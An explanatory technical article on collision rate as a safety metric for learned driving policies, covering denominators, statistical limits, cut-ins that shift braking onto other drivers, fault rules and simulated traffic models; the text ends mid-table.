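# Collision rate as a safety metric for learned driving models, and what it misses

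## What does a collision rate measure, and why is it the headline number?

A learned driving model, or driving policy, is a neural network that turns what a vehicle observes, such as camera images or the positions of nearby cars and lanes, into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers call the vehicle it controls during a test the ego vehicle. They usually compare policies by letting each one drive in a simulator and counting its crashes. The collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the amount of driving, and papers often list it first among their results. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports in its abstract a collision rate three times lower than that of earlier methods.

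### How driving policies learn, and how researchers test them

In imitation learning, the network copies human drivers. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the network on recorded situations until its action in each one is close to what the human driver did. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) describe the main weakness in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. The recordings cover only the situations that human drivers got into. A small steering error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next error tends to be larger, and the errors compound.

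Reinforcement learning trains a policy without demonstrations. The policy acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour actions that bring more reward over time. Designers usually include collisions in the reward. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and nothing else. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, set the penalty for hitting another vehicle at *C*(1 + 0.1*v*), where *v* is the speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 m/s brings twice the penalty of one at almost no speed. They drew *C* at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated driver, so the penalty strongly discourages some drivers from colliding and barely affects others.

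A policy that learns by trial and error also needs traffic to practise in. In self-play, copies of the policy drive all the vehicles at once. The traffic improves as the policy does, so the training scenarios get harder without anyone designing them, as *TerraZero* (2026) points out. In the best-known example, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used the Gigaflow simulator to train a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors and with no human driving data. But copies of one policy can settle on conventions that work among themselves and confuse people. To counter this, Cornelisse and colleagues used 30 minutes of recorded human driving to keep the policy close to how people drive, and Gao and colleagues alternated steps of reinforcement learning with steps of imitation.

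A driving policy can be tested open-loop, by comparing its plan with a recording that the plan cannot change, or closed-loop, by letting it drive in a scene that changes with its actions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example in which a behaviour-cloned policy follows a car that slows to a stop. The policy keeps planning straight ahead and runs into the car. After self-play training, the same network slows down and steers around it. A failure like this develops over several seconds of the policy's own driving, so a collision rate is most informative when it comes from a closed-loop test. Even then, the surrounding cars may only repeat recorded movements (log replay), so they will not brake for the policy's car.

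### The formula and its denominators

The usual formula, here as it stands in *CCFM* (2026), is a plain average over *M* simulated scenarios:

$$CR = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{q=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}(\text{collision occurs in scenario } q)$$

Each scenario counts as 1 if it contains a collision and 0 if it does not, so two crashes in one scenario count once. In *CCFM*, a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, a higher rate is better. Other researchers divide the number of collisions by distance. *PlanRL* (2026) reports collisions per kilometre, with separate figures for pedestrians, vehicles and static objects, and *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) reports collisions per 100 metres.

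This choice can turn a ranking upside down. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, trained twelve policies in the simulator CARLA, each with a different reward, and published three collision rates for every one. An episode ended at the first collision, when the car got stuck or left its lane, or after 3 kilometres. Four of the twelve show the problem (training figures, averaged over three runs):

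| Policy | Distance per episode | Share of episodes with a collision | Collisions per 1,000 time steps | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | 14 m | 0.083 | 3.028 | 130.77 |
| VLM-SR | 53 m | 0.024 | 0.192 | 42.73 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 1,347 m | 0.190 | 0.357 | 1.61 |
| Revolve-auto | 1,284 m | 0.930 | 0.281 | 0.81 |

Revolve-auto, whose reward function was written by a language model, crashed in 93% of its episodes, the highest share of the twelve models, but it had the fewest collisions per kilometre. It drove far enough in each episode that it nearly always crashed eventually. TIRL-SAC, which had a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, learned to hardly move, so its collision rate is low per episode but very high per kilometre. Measuring collisions per time step can also favour a model that hardly moves, because time passes while the car stands still. VLM-SR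 has the lowest rate per time step, at an average speed of 1.49 km/h.

(The columns do not quite fit together. A share of 0.083 over 14 metres works out at about 6 collisions per kilometre, not 131. Perhaps the published figure averages over episodes and a few very short ones dominate it. The ranking reverses with either number.)

Episodes also differ in length between benchmarks, and a low collision rate per episode can mean frequent crashes if the episodes are short. The best policies of Cornelisse and colleagues caused a collision in about 0.6% of 10,000 test scenes from recorded traffic, each lasting at most nine seconds. If ordinary traffic were like those scenes, that would be about one collision every 25 minutes. For human drivers, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and up to one crash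 per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Those two figures may not count the same kinds of crash, but they suggest that the risk in a kilometre of driving depends on where it is driven.

Gigaflow's results vary the most between tests. Its policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents in traffic made up of copies of itself. In 44,097 short scenes on Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded traffic, the same policy had 187 collisions. The scenes are under 100 metres long, so that is at least one collision every 24 km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and attributed nearly all of them to the benchmark's traffic and starting positions. Even if some of those attributions are wrong, a collision rate depends on the test as well as the policy, so rates from different tests are hard to compare.

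### Why contact comes first

None of this makes the collision rate a bad measure, and the reasons for putting it first are strong ones.

Contact is easy to detect. A simulator stores the outline of every object, and a collision is an overlap between two outlines. Gao and colleagues check the ego vehicle's bounding box against those of other road users, and *SCORP* (2026) uses a similar test on rotated rectangles. Positions from real sensors jitter a little, so the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab benchmark counts a collision only after three consecutive steps of overlap and ends it after five clear steps. Counting collisions takes little judgement beyond this. Counting rude merges requires deciding how close is too close and how hard is too hard, and laboratories can reasonably disagree on both.

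People seldom dispute whether two vehicles touched, though they do argue about who caused a crash, and benchmarks have their own rules for assigning fault.

Collisions cause most of the harm on the road. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the toll on American roads in 2013 at 2.3 million reported injuries and 32,719 deaths, and any measure of road safety should track those harms. Crash figures also exist for human drivers, so a collision rate at least allows a comparison with people.

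Collision rate also helps identify dangerous policies that rank above safer ones on resemblance to human driving. When Gao and colleagues trained a policy by imitation alone, it stayed closer to the human driver's path than any of their mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning, but it also crashed the most, in 22.9% of the test scenes. With four steps of reinforcement learning to each step of imitation, the policy strayed slightly further from the human path and crashed in 8.9%. Similarly, the imitation-learning system that Cornelisse and colleagues used for comparison scored highest on resemblance to human traffic (0.755, against 0.725 for their own policy) but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, compared with 0.6–0.7% for their policy.

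Collisions also tend to lead to other failures. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets (2026)* analyzes the infractions of an existing policy in CARLA and traces most of the harmful ones back to a collision, so collisions are probably the first problem to fix.

### What zero collisions can prove

The better a policy is, the more episodes it takes to estimate its collision rate reliably. A policy that drives 500 episodes without a collision may still have a true collision rate above zero. If that rate is *p* and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no collisions is (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. So at 95% confidence, the clean record rules out only rates above about 0.6%. A policy that crashes in one of every 200 episodes on average would still produce such a record about 8% of the time.

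According to the statistical rule of three, if *n* trials produce no events, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate is roughly 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a policy crashes in fewer than one episode in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 episodes without a crash. The rule assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble the driving that matters, so 500 runs over the same few junctions are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

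Many published tests are smaller than that. One of the policies in Huang and colleagues' final test had no collisions, but the test consisted of ten routes with three training runs, or 30 trials, and 30 clean trials are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The policy also travelled only 3.6 metres per trial on average. Gao and colleagues used 337 test scenes. Their best variant had 30 collisions (8.9%) and the best earlier method had 91 (27.0%), a gap too large to be explained by chance. But their next-best variant, with eight steps of reinforcement learning per step of imitation, had 42 collisions, and the difference between 42 and 30 could easily be luck. The best variant's rate of 0.9% for hitting static objects is based on three crashes.

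On real roads serious events are much rarer, and the same arithmetic becomes forbidding. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, worked it out in 2016, when Google's test fleet had 55 cars and about 1.3 million autonomous miles behind it. They asked how many miles *n* a fleet must drive without a failure to show, with confidence *C*, that it gets through any given mile safely with probability *R*:

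$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That best case assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if deaths do occur, estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, and even then a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only an even chance of passing the test.

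Ordinary crashes take far fewer miles to measure. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and by the same rule, about 1.6 million crash-free miles would show that a fleet matches that rate. Fleet sizes have changed since 2016, and robotaxi companies now have their own crash records, but rarer events still take more miles to measure. Road testing can therefore establish the frequency of minor crashes fairly soon, but the frequency of deaths only after a very long time. Kilometres are easy to accumulate in simulation, but Gigaflow's two results suggest that a million of them among copies of the same policy may be weak evidence of how it would drive in other kinds of traffic.

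### What the count leaves out

More driving would fix the statistics. It would do nothing about what a collision rate omits by definition, however many kilometres go into it.

Much dangerous driving ends without contact. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their self-play policy, without the human anchor, drove very fast, swerved around other cars and threaded through narrow gaps. It finished its episodes in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored policy. Getting through a gap without contact added nothing to its collision rate, however narrow the margin. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations by their policies. Most were harmless, because nobody else was near or the car gave way in the wrong place. In 14%, the policy drove on and created a dangerous situation. Yet their better policy hit other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow's did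 in the same simulator.

A collision count can also be zero because other drivers avoided the crash. In another failure that Sisask and colleagues describe, the ego vehicle pulls out to pass the car in front while a third car is coming the other way. Both brake in time, then stay stopped because neither does anything to resolve the situation. The oncoming car had to stop because of the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, but the collision count is zero, just as it would be if the ego vehicle had waited behind. If another driver swerves to miss the ego vehicle and hits a parked van, a count of the ego vehicle's own contacts does not change either. On a real road, a policy as timid as TIRL-SAC would also burden other drivers, because everyone behind it would have to wait or find a way round.

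Collision rate also ignores severity, since a scrape in a car park and a crash at motorway speed each add one to the count. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity as the change in velocity at impact, a common stand-in for the risk of injury to the people inside. The human anchor cut the rate of collisions that the policy caused from 2.1% to 0.6%, and the share of those collisions above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, from 23.3% to 2.0%. Severe collisions therefore became roughly forty times rarer, while the collision rate fell by a factor of about three and a half. The forty is very rough, because 2.0% of so few collisions is about one crash.

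One policy's collisions can also be more frequent but less severe than another's. In the final test of Huang and colleagues, an earlier policy of theirs, VLM-RL, collided in three of 30 trials (10%), at an average of 10.09 km/h. DriveVLM-RL collided in six (20%), at an average of 1.75 km/h. VLM-RL has the better collision rate, but its faster collisions would presumably be worse for a pedestrian.

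## How can a driving policy keep its collision rate low by making others brake?

Two moving vehicles usually collide because one driver creates a traffic conflict, a situation in which the two would collide if neither changed its motion, and nobody resolves it in time. So a policy can avoid collisions by not creating conflicts, or it can create them and rely on the other driver to brake. As long as the other driver brakes, the collision rate is the same.

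Sisask and colleagues tested which car gives way when the same policy drives both. They staged 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between a car on the main road and a car on a side road. The side-road car had to yield, and the two would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car with priority let the other go first. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the policy and reran the encounters, the outcome changed in only one. The policy had learned to resolve conflicts, but apparently not which car was supposed to yield.

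Their training records also suggest how much a careless driver's collision count depends on the other drivers. Here, a driver counts as careless if its randomly drawn collision penalty was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of careless drivers made up 1% of all pairs but had 8% of the collisions, and 49% of collisions involved at least one careless driver. With evenly spread penalties, about 18% of pairs should contain exactly one careless driver, so these pairs collided roughly 3.6 times as often as pairs with none, and pairs with two about 13 times as often. A careless driver therefore collided about 70% less often when paired with a careful driver than with another careless one.

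### One cut-in, worked through

Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes and ends up 8 m ahead of a car going 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) faster. The ego vehicle then holds its speed. How hard does the follower have to brake?

If the follower brakes at a constant rate *a*, it needs Δ*v*/*a* seconds to lose the speed difference Δ*v*. Over that time the average closing speed is Δ*v*/2, so the follower uses up Δ*v*²/2*a* of the gap. Setting this equal to the gap *d* gives the required deceleration, the constant braking that just avoids contact:

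$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d}$$

Here that is 36/16, or 2.25 m/s², which is ordinary braking. But the gap shrinks by 6 m for every second in which the follower does nothing, so with a reaction delay *t* the formula becomes

$$a_{\text{req}}(t) = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(d - \Delta v\, t)}$$

| Follower starts braking after | Gap left | Required deceleration | Collisions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
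| 0 s | 8.0 m | 2.25 m/s² | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 5.0 m | 3.6 m/s² | 0 |
| 0.8 s | 3.2 m | 5.6 m/s² | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 9.0 m/s² | 0, if the tyres hold |
| 1.2 s | 0.8 m | 22.5 m/s² | 1 |

A vehicle's maximum deceleration is roughly the friction coefficient of its tyres times gravitational acceleration. Sisask and colleagues gave their simulated vehicles coefficients between 0.7 and 1.3, so their maximum decelerations ranged from 6.9 to 12.8 m/s². Braking at 9 m/s² requires a coefficient of about 0.92, which is close to the limit on a good dry road, and over a third of the simulated vehicles could not have braked that hard.

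The ego vehicle does the same thing in all five rows. The collision count is zero if there is no contact, whether the follower eases off slightly or makes an emergency stop. A follower braking at 9 m/s² hits the ego vehicle at about 4.6 m/s (17 km/h) if it starts braking 0.2 seconds later. Time-to-collision, the time until contact if both vehicles keep their present motion, is 1.3 seconds at the cut-in regardless of what the follower does next.

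Simulated followers can also react much faster than people. In the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues used, every car chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 8 m/s². A copy of the policy that responds at the next step needs to brake at only 2.4 m/s², and it could wait 0.95 seconds and still avoid contact. In Gigaflow, the cars brake at no more than 5 m/s² and, during training, act every 0.3 seconds. A follower there has about 0.7 seconds to start braking, which is enough for roughly two decisions. A copy of the policy can meet either deadline every time, but a person checking a mirror may not. A cut-in that is easily handled in self-play could therefore be an emergency for a human driver.

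### Why the reward favours cutting in

Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, so a reward is worth slightly less for each step it takes to reach. Cornelisse and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step. With their reward of +1 for reaching the destination, arriving after five seconds is worth 0.605 at the start of the trip, and arriving after four is worth 0.669. If a cut-in saves that second, and a crash subtracts a point and prevents arrival, then cutting in gives a higher expected reward as long as fewer than about 4% of following drivers fail to brake.

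In self-play, followers should seldom fail to brake. A crash takes a point from the follower as well as the ego vehicle, while braking only delays the follower a little, so braking is nearly always its better choice. Training then pushes both cars towards an arrangement in which one cuts in and the other brakes. The delay lowers the follower's return but not the ego vehicle's, which an economist would call an externality. Researchers who try to measure it use the term "courtesy cost" for how much worse off another road user is because of what the ego vehicle did.

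Cornelisse and colleagues attribute their policy's hurry to discounting. They point out that human drivers want to arrive on time but aren't trying to arrive as quickly as possible. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause. Several simulators give a reward only at the destination and then remove the car, which encourages it to accelerate unnaturally and leaves an emptier, easier road for the other cars. Removal also means that a car that has cut in can no longer be hit from behind.

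A collision rate of zero in reactive traffic is therefore hard to interpret. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a policy that merged with no collisions and no failed merges when the surrounding cars used the same policy or the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that makes a car slow down for the one in front. Both kinds of car can make room for a merging vehicle, so the policy may have chosen safe gaps, the cars behind may have slowed down for it, or both. A better check is to test the policy among cars that hold a constant speed, as a distracted or uncooperative driver might, and the paper also tests with such cars.

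### The same training with and without human data

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues published the most direct comparison of a policy that learned only from self-play with one that also learned how people drive. Both policies used the same network, simulator and simple reward for arriving safely, and both trained on 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The reward did not account for gaps, yielding or other people's braking.

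The only difference was an anchor. The researchers first trained a small network by behaviour cloning, on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving in nine-second recordings. They froze it and then, during self-play, penalised the policy for drifting away from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big]$$

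The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. In the second, *τ* is the anchor, *π* is the policy, and *o* is what the car observes. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's. It grows quickly when the policy assigns almost no probability to an action the anchor would often take, such as waiting. The weight *λ* was only 0.075. The anchor did not need to drive well. Driving among cars that repeated recorded movements, the 30-minute anchor reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road 37% of the time, while the policy trained with its help did so 97% of the time.

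The test used 10,000 held-out scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The policy drove every car in one version and only the ego vehicle in another, where the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

| Human driving used | Collisions in self-play | Any collision, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | Left the road, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
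| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The collision rate did distinguish policies trained with human data from those trained without it. Adding 30 minutes or 3 hours of human driving data cut the collision rate in self-play from 1.0% to 0.2%, and the at-fault collision rate in replayed traffic from 2.1% to between 0.6% and 0.7%. These results count against using the study as proof that collision rates fail to reflect inconsiderate driving. A broader measure of success barely differed between the two kinds of policy. The share of trips in replayed traffic that reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road was 0.967 without human data and 0.968 with 30 minutes of it, because the policy trained with human data had fewer collisions but left the road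 more often.

The unanchored policy's at-fault rate also depended more on which cars it drove among. The rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher among replayed cars than among copies of itself, while for the anchored policies the difference was about 0.2 points. The larger gap could be because the policy had got used to its copies making room for it, which replayed cars never do, but it could also be because the policy had merely learned odd conventions.

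Episodes averaged 3.8 seconds without the anchor and 6.4 seconds with it. If those averages hold for the ego vehicle in replayed traffic, the unanchored car had much less time in which to hit anything. Its at-fault collision rate was then five to six times the anchored car's per second of driving, compared with three or three and a half times per scene. The two cars' driving styles differed mostly in speed rather than path. The unanchored car was on average 13.3 m ahead of or behind the human driver's position along the route, and 2.4 m to one side. The anchor cut these distances to 5.6 m and 1.3 m.

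The policy without the anchor also had more severe crashes. The change in velocity exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of its collisions, against 2.0% with the anchor. For two cars of equal mass, this change is 0.55 times the closing speed, so reaching 15 mph takes a closing speed of about 44 km/h. The two policies were otherwise similar. The change exceeded 5 mph in 61.6% of collisions without the anchor and 56.9% with it, and the average change was 2.10 m/s without it and 1.78 m/s with it. The anchor seems to have removed the very fast crashes and left the ordinary ones about as severe as before.

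### The cut-ins that nobody counted

Cornelisse and colleagues write that the anchored policy keeps larger following distances, avoids cutting in and yields at intersections. This finding matters most for other drivers, but it has the weakest support. It rests on a qualitative analysis, illustrated with videos that they call representative. They give no count of cut-ins, no distribution of gaps, and no measurement of how hard the cars behind had to brake. The shorter trips and higher speeds are consistent with their description, but they don't show an effect on other drivers, because a car can also drive fast on an empty road.

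Replayed traffic could not have supplied the missing number. A replayed car does not brake, so when the ego vehicle cuts in with too small a gap, the follower drives into it. The fault rule then excludes the collision, because it counts a collision against the ego vehicle only if the other car was in front of it at impact and the ego vehicle was moving towards that car. The rule is needed because a replayed car will also run into an ego vehicle that has stopped properly, such as one waiting at a junction. But it also excludes collisions that the ego vehicle caused by cutting in. In the worked example, the ego vehicle's at-fault count would be zero in all five rows.

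Subtracting one column of the table from another gives the collisions that the rule excused. They occurred in 0.6% of scenes for the unanchored policy, 1.3% with 30 minutes of human data, and 1.0% with three hours. If the unanchored policy was constantly cutting in on replayed cars, one might expect it to have the most excused collisions. Perhaps it was too fast for many cars to catch, or reached its destination and disappeared before they arrived, while the anchored car waited and was hit from behind. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and they do not add to the evidence from the videos.

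A harder test gives weak evidence that the unanchored policy relied on other drivers to brake more than the anchored one did. The researchers picked the 200 scenes in which the ego vehicle's path crossed the most other paths. They ran each scene ten times with replayed traffic and ten times with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model and can brake. The unanchored policy's at-fault rate was 4.9% in replayed traffic and 3.8% in traffic that could brake, while the rates for the policy with a 30-minute anchor were 2.6% and 2.8%. The drop from 4.9% to 3.8% is under two standard errors, so it alone could be chance. However, all five unanchored policies, trained on between 10 and 50,000 maps, did better when the traffic could brake, compared with only two of the eight anchored policies trained on 10,000 maps or more.

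The comparison between the two kinds of traffic is confounded because cars under the Intelligent Driver Model also follow different paths from the recorded ones. Researchers could easily add a direct test, since a simulator stores every car's position and speed at every step. Each time the ego vehicle enters a lane, they could compute the follower's required deceleration, both in self-play and in Intelligent Driver Model traffic. It is plausible that a small amount of human data makes a policy more considerate, but no one has yet measured this.

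### Gigaflow's defensive driver

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had worked on the same problem in February 2025 without any human data. They wanted a "defensive driver which does not require cooperation of other traffic participants", so they combined a hand-designed reward with deliberately unreliable traffic.

The reward had nine terms. A car earned points for reaching its waypoints, keeping to its lane and moving forward. It lost points for collisions (more at higher speed), leaving the road, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and acceleration or jerk beyond a comfortable limit. It also lost a little for every time step except when standing still, and this exception made cars more likely to wait at junctions.

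None of the nine reward terms penalizes a car for making another car brake. The comfort term comes closest, but it covers only the car's own motion. In the worked example, a follower that brakes at 5 m/s² may lose comfort points, while the car that cut in still rides smoothly and earns reward for moving forward. One network drives both cars, but each car receives its own reward, so any penalty for the braking goes to the follower.

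Gigaflow's unreliable traffic discourages a policy from relying on others to brake. Up to 5% of cars occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at arbitrary moments. Reward weights also varied from car to car, so some drivers were cautious and others took large risks. A car could observe its neighbours' position, speed and size, but not their goals, their reward weights or whether they were blind. Any cut-in therefore carried some chance that the follower would not react. In the earlier calculation, a failure rate of about 4% was enough to make a cut-in not worthwhile. That figure does not carry over exactly, because Gigaflow's penalties were different and its blind drivers were blind only some of the time, but the risk of an unresponsive follower still discourages cutting in.

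Blind followers discourage the policy from entering conflicts that the ego vehicle cannot escape alone, but not from cutting in where the ego vehicle could still accelerate or swerve away if the follower failed to react. An attentive follower brakes first in these cases, so the ego vehicle never needs its escape route and receives the same reward as if the lane had been empty. A policy can therefore be defensive, in the sense that it never depends on others for its safety, and still make them brake.

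The published results are consistent with a policy that rarely causes crashes, but they don't measure how it affects the cars around it. Of the policy's 187 collisions on Waymax, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed 104 to the behaviour of the benchmark's cars, such as swerving straight into the ego vehicle. Another 78 came from scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. They judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers were assessing their own policy, though they published a video of every case for others to check. The record of more than 3 million km between incidents comes from traffic in which every car was about as ready to brake for the others as the design allowed. For that run, the researchers set every car's reward weights to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances and let the cars act more often.

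Cornelisse and colleagues object that tuning nine terms by hand is slow and brittle, and they offer the human anchor as a substitute that takes less work. *TerraZero* objects that an earlier version of anchoring ties the policy to whatever the recorded drivers did and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. In practice the constraint seems fairly weak, since the final policy far outperforms its anchor. Chang and colleagues, who anchor self-play to a large pretrained traffic model, found something similar. Even with a poor reference model, which scored 0.64 for resemblance to recorded human traffic, their policy reached 0.73.

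A more serious limit is that an anchored policy can be only about as considerate as the drivers in its training data. Penalising unusual driving reduces cut-ins if the recorded drivers seldom cut in, and the Cornelisse study used recordings of expert drivers driving Waymo's own cars. The same formula applied to half an hour of rush-hour taxi driving might have produced a less considerate policy, perhaps with much the same collision rate.

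Another option is to train in traffic that never gives way. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against replayed cars. In replayed traffic, these policies had an at-fault rate of 0.2–0.3%, lower than that of any anchored policy, helped by having trained in the same kind of traffic. Among copies of themselves, their rate was higher, at 0.8–1.2%, so training with cars that never yield did not teach them to deal with cars that also adjust.

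Randomising rewards does not seem to be enough on its own to stop a policy from relying on others to brake. Sisask and colleagues varied the reward weights from driver to driver, as Gigaflow did, but used a network about a tenth of the size. They concluded that their policies relied too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. In about six of the 56 failures they reviewed on Waymax (11%), the ego vehicle moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or from behind. If the other vehicle had braked in time, the manoeuvre would not have been counted as a failure.

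## How do simulated traffic, fault rules and benchmark scores shape the result?

The people who design a simulation's traffic decide whether the other vehicle brakes in time. They, or the benchmark's designers, also decide which collisions count against the ego vehicle and how much a collision lowers the final score. So the same policy can look reckless in one test and nearly faultless in another, even if it drives the same way in both.

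### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

In log replay, the other cars repeat what their human drivers did, which is realistic only while the ego vehicle does what the recorded car did. If the ego vehicle drives more slowly, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and runs into it. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a widely used planning benchmark, cites earlier work in which this lack of reaction caused most of the interventions in a closed-loop simulation.

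Their benchmark therefore has a reactive mode as well. According to the documentation of nuplan-devkit, the benchmark's software kit, only the vehicles react in this mode, and pedestrians still repeat the recording. The vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000 to describe congested traffic. It gives a car's acceleration *a* from its speed *v*, the gap *g* to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed Δ*v*:

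$$a = a_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{v^4}{v_0^4} - \frac{(s^*)^2}{g^2}\right), \qquad s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}\right)$$

Here *v*₀ is the driver's desired speed and *s*\* is the desired gap. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance *s*₀, a time headway *T* multiplied by the speed, and a margin that grows with the closing speed. The constant *b* is a comfortable braking rate. On an empty road the last term is zero and the car speeds up until it reaches *v*₀. If the gap is half the desired gap, the last term is 4 and the car brakes at more than three times *a*<sub>max</sub>.

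Because the formula squares the ratio of the two gaps, an IDM car brakes very hard when another car cuts in. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle ends up 8 m ahead of a car going 6 m/s faster. Suppose that this follower is driving at its desired speed of 12 m/s. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for testing camera-based policies, sets *a*<sub>max</sub> to 2 m/s², *b* to 3 m/s², *T* to 1.2 s and *s*₀ to 2.5 m. With those values, the follower's desired gap is 31.6 m and it brakes at 31 m/s². That is about 14 times the 2.25 m/s² that would have been enough, and more than three times what tyres can manage on a good dry road. The printed algorithm doesn't limit this braking, though the code may. Without a limit, the follower would resolve the conflict in a single 0.25-second step by slowing from 12 m/s to about 4 m/s.

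The result depends heavily on the settings. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), the appendix to another benchmark, lists nuPlan's default values for an IDM driver, which give 26 m/s² in the same situation. It also lists an "aggressive" driver with no time headway, for which the formula gives 3.4 m/s². A count of hard braking in IDM traffic would measure these settings as much as the ego vehicle's driving.

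IDM cars also react faster than people. In AETHER they respond at the next time step, whereas the simulator's pedestrian model has a reaction delay of 0.6 seconds. But they can only speed up or slow down along their path, not swerve or change lanes, and they respond only to what is ahead on that path. *nuPlan-R* (2025) shows a junction where an IDM car always forces its way through, as if the ego vehicle were not there. So IDM traffic may react too well to a car that cuts in but yield too rarely to one that crosses its path. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), which uses IDM traffic in its tests, also warns that IDM cars can react unnaturally.

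A network trained on recorded traffic can drive the other cars instead. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner in all three kinds of traffic. A model called SMART drives its learned cars, picking each car's next movement from a set of 1,024 short motions. The learned cars in *nuPlan-R* can shift sideways to make room, and they yield at the junction where the IDM car did not. Replacing IDM traffic with these cars lowered the score of a simple rule-based planner from 72.4 to 70.8 on one set of scenes and from 62.3 to 57.5 on another. That planner also uses the IDM, so it may have scored higher in IDM traffic because the other cars followed the same rule.

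Traffic models trained on recordings have few examples of reckless cut-ins, so they must extrapolate how the car behind would respond to one. The simulated car may brake like a person or do something no driver would.

The best-known test of whether simulated traffic is realistic is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A traffic model receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The realism score measures how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the spread of the 32 simulations, for features such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. A weighted average combines the features into one number between 0 and 1. The score covers all road users, including the ego vehicle, but it measures how closely they resemble recorded traffic, so it doesn't reward a model for simulating more considerate driving.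 If the recorded drivers often cut in, the simulated ones should too. A high score also doesn't guarantee few crashes, as the comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues showed.

### The same drives in two kinds of traffic

Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of traffic matters. They used AETHER, which rebuilds recorded street scenes in three dimensions and renders what the ego vehicle's cameras and laser scanner would pick up, so policies that work from raw sensor data can drive in them. They tested four published policies in 55 scenes. Each policy had three starts per scene, one at the recorded position and speed and two with small random shifts. From each start it drove for up to 12 seconds, once in log replay and once in reactive traffic, where cars followed their recorded paths but braked according to the IDM when something blocked them. Four runs failed for technical reasons,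 which left 656 pairs of runs.

| Policy | Pairs | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 161 | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 165 | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 165 | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
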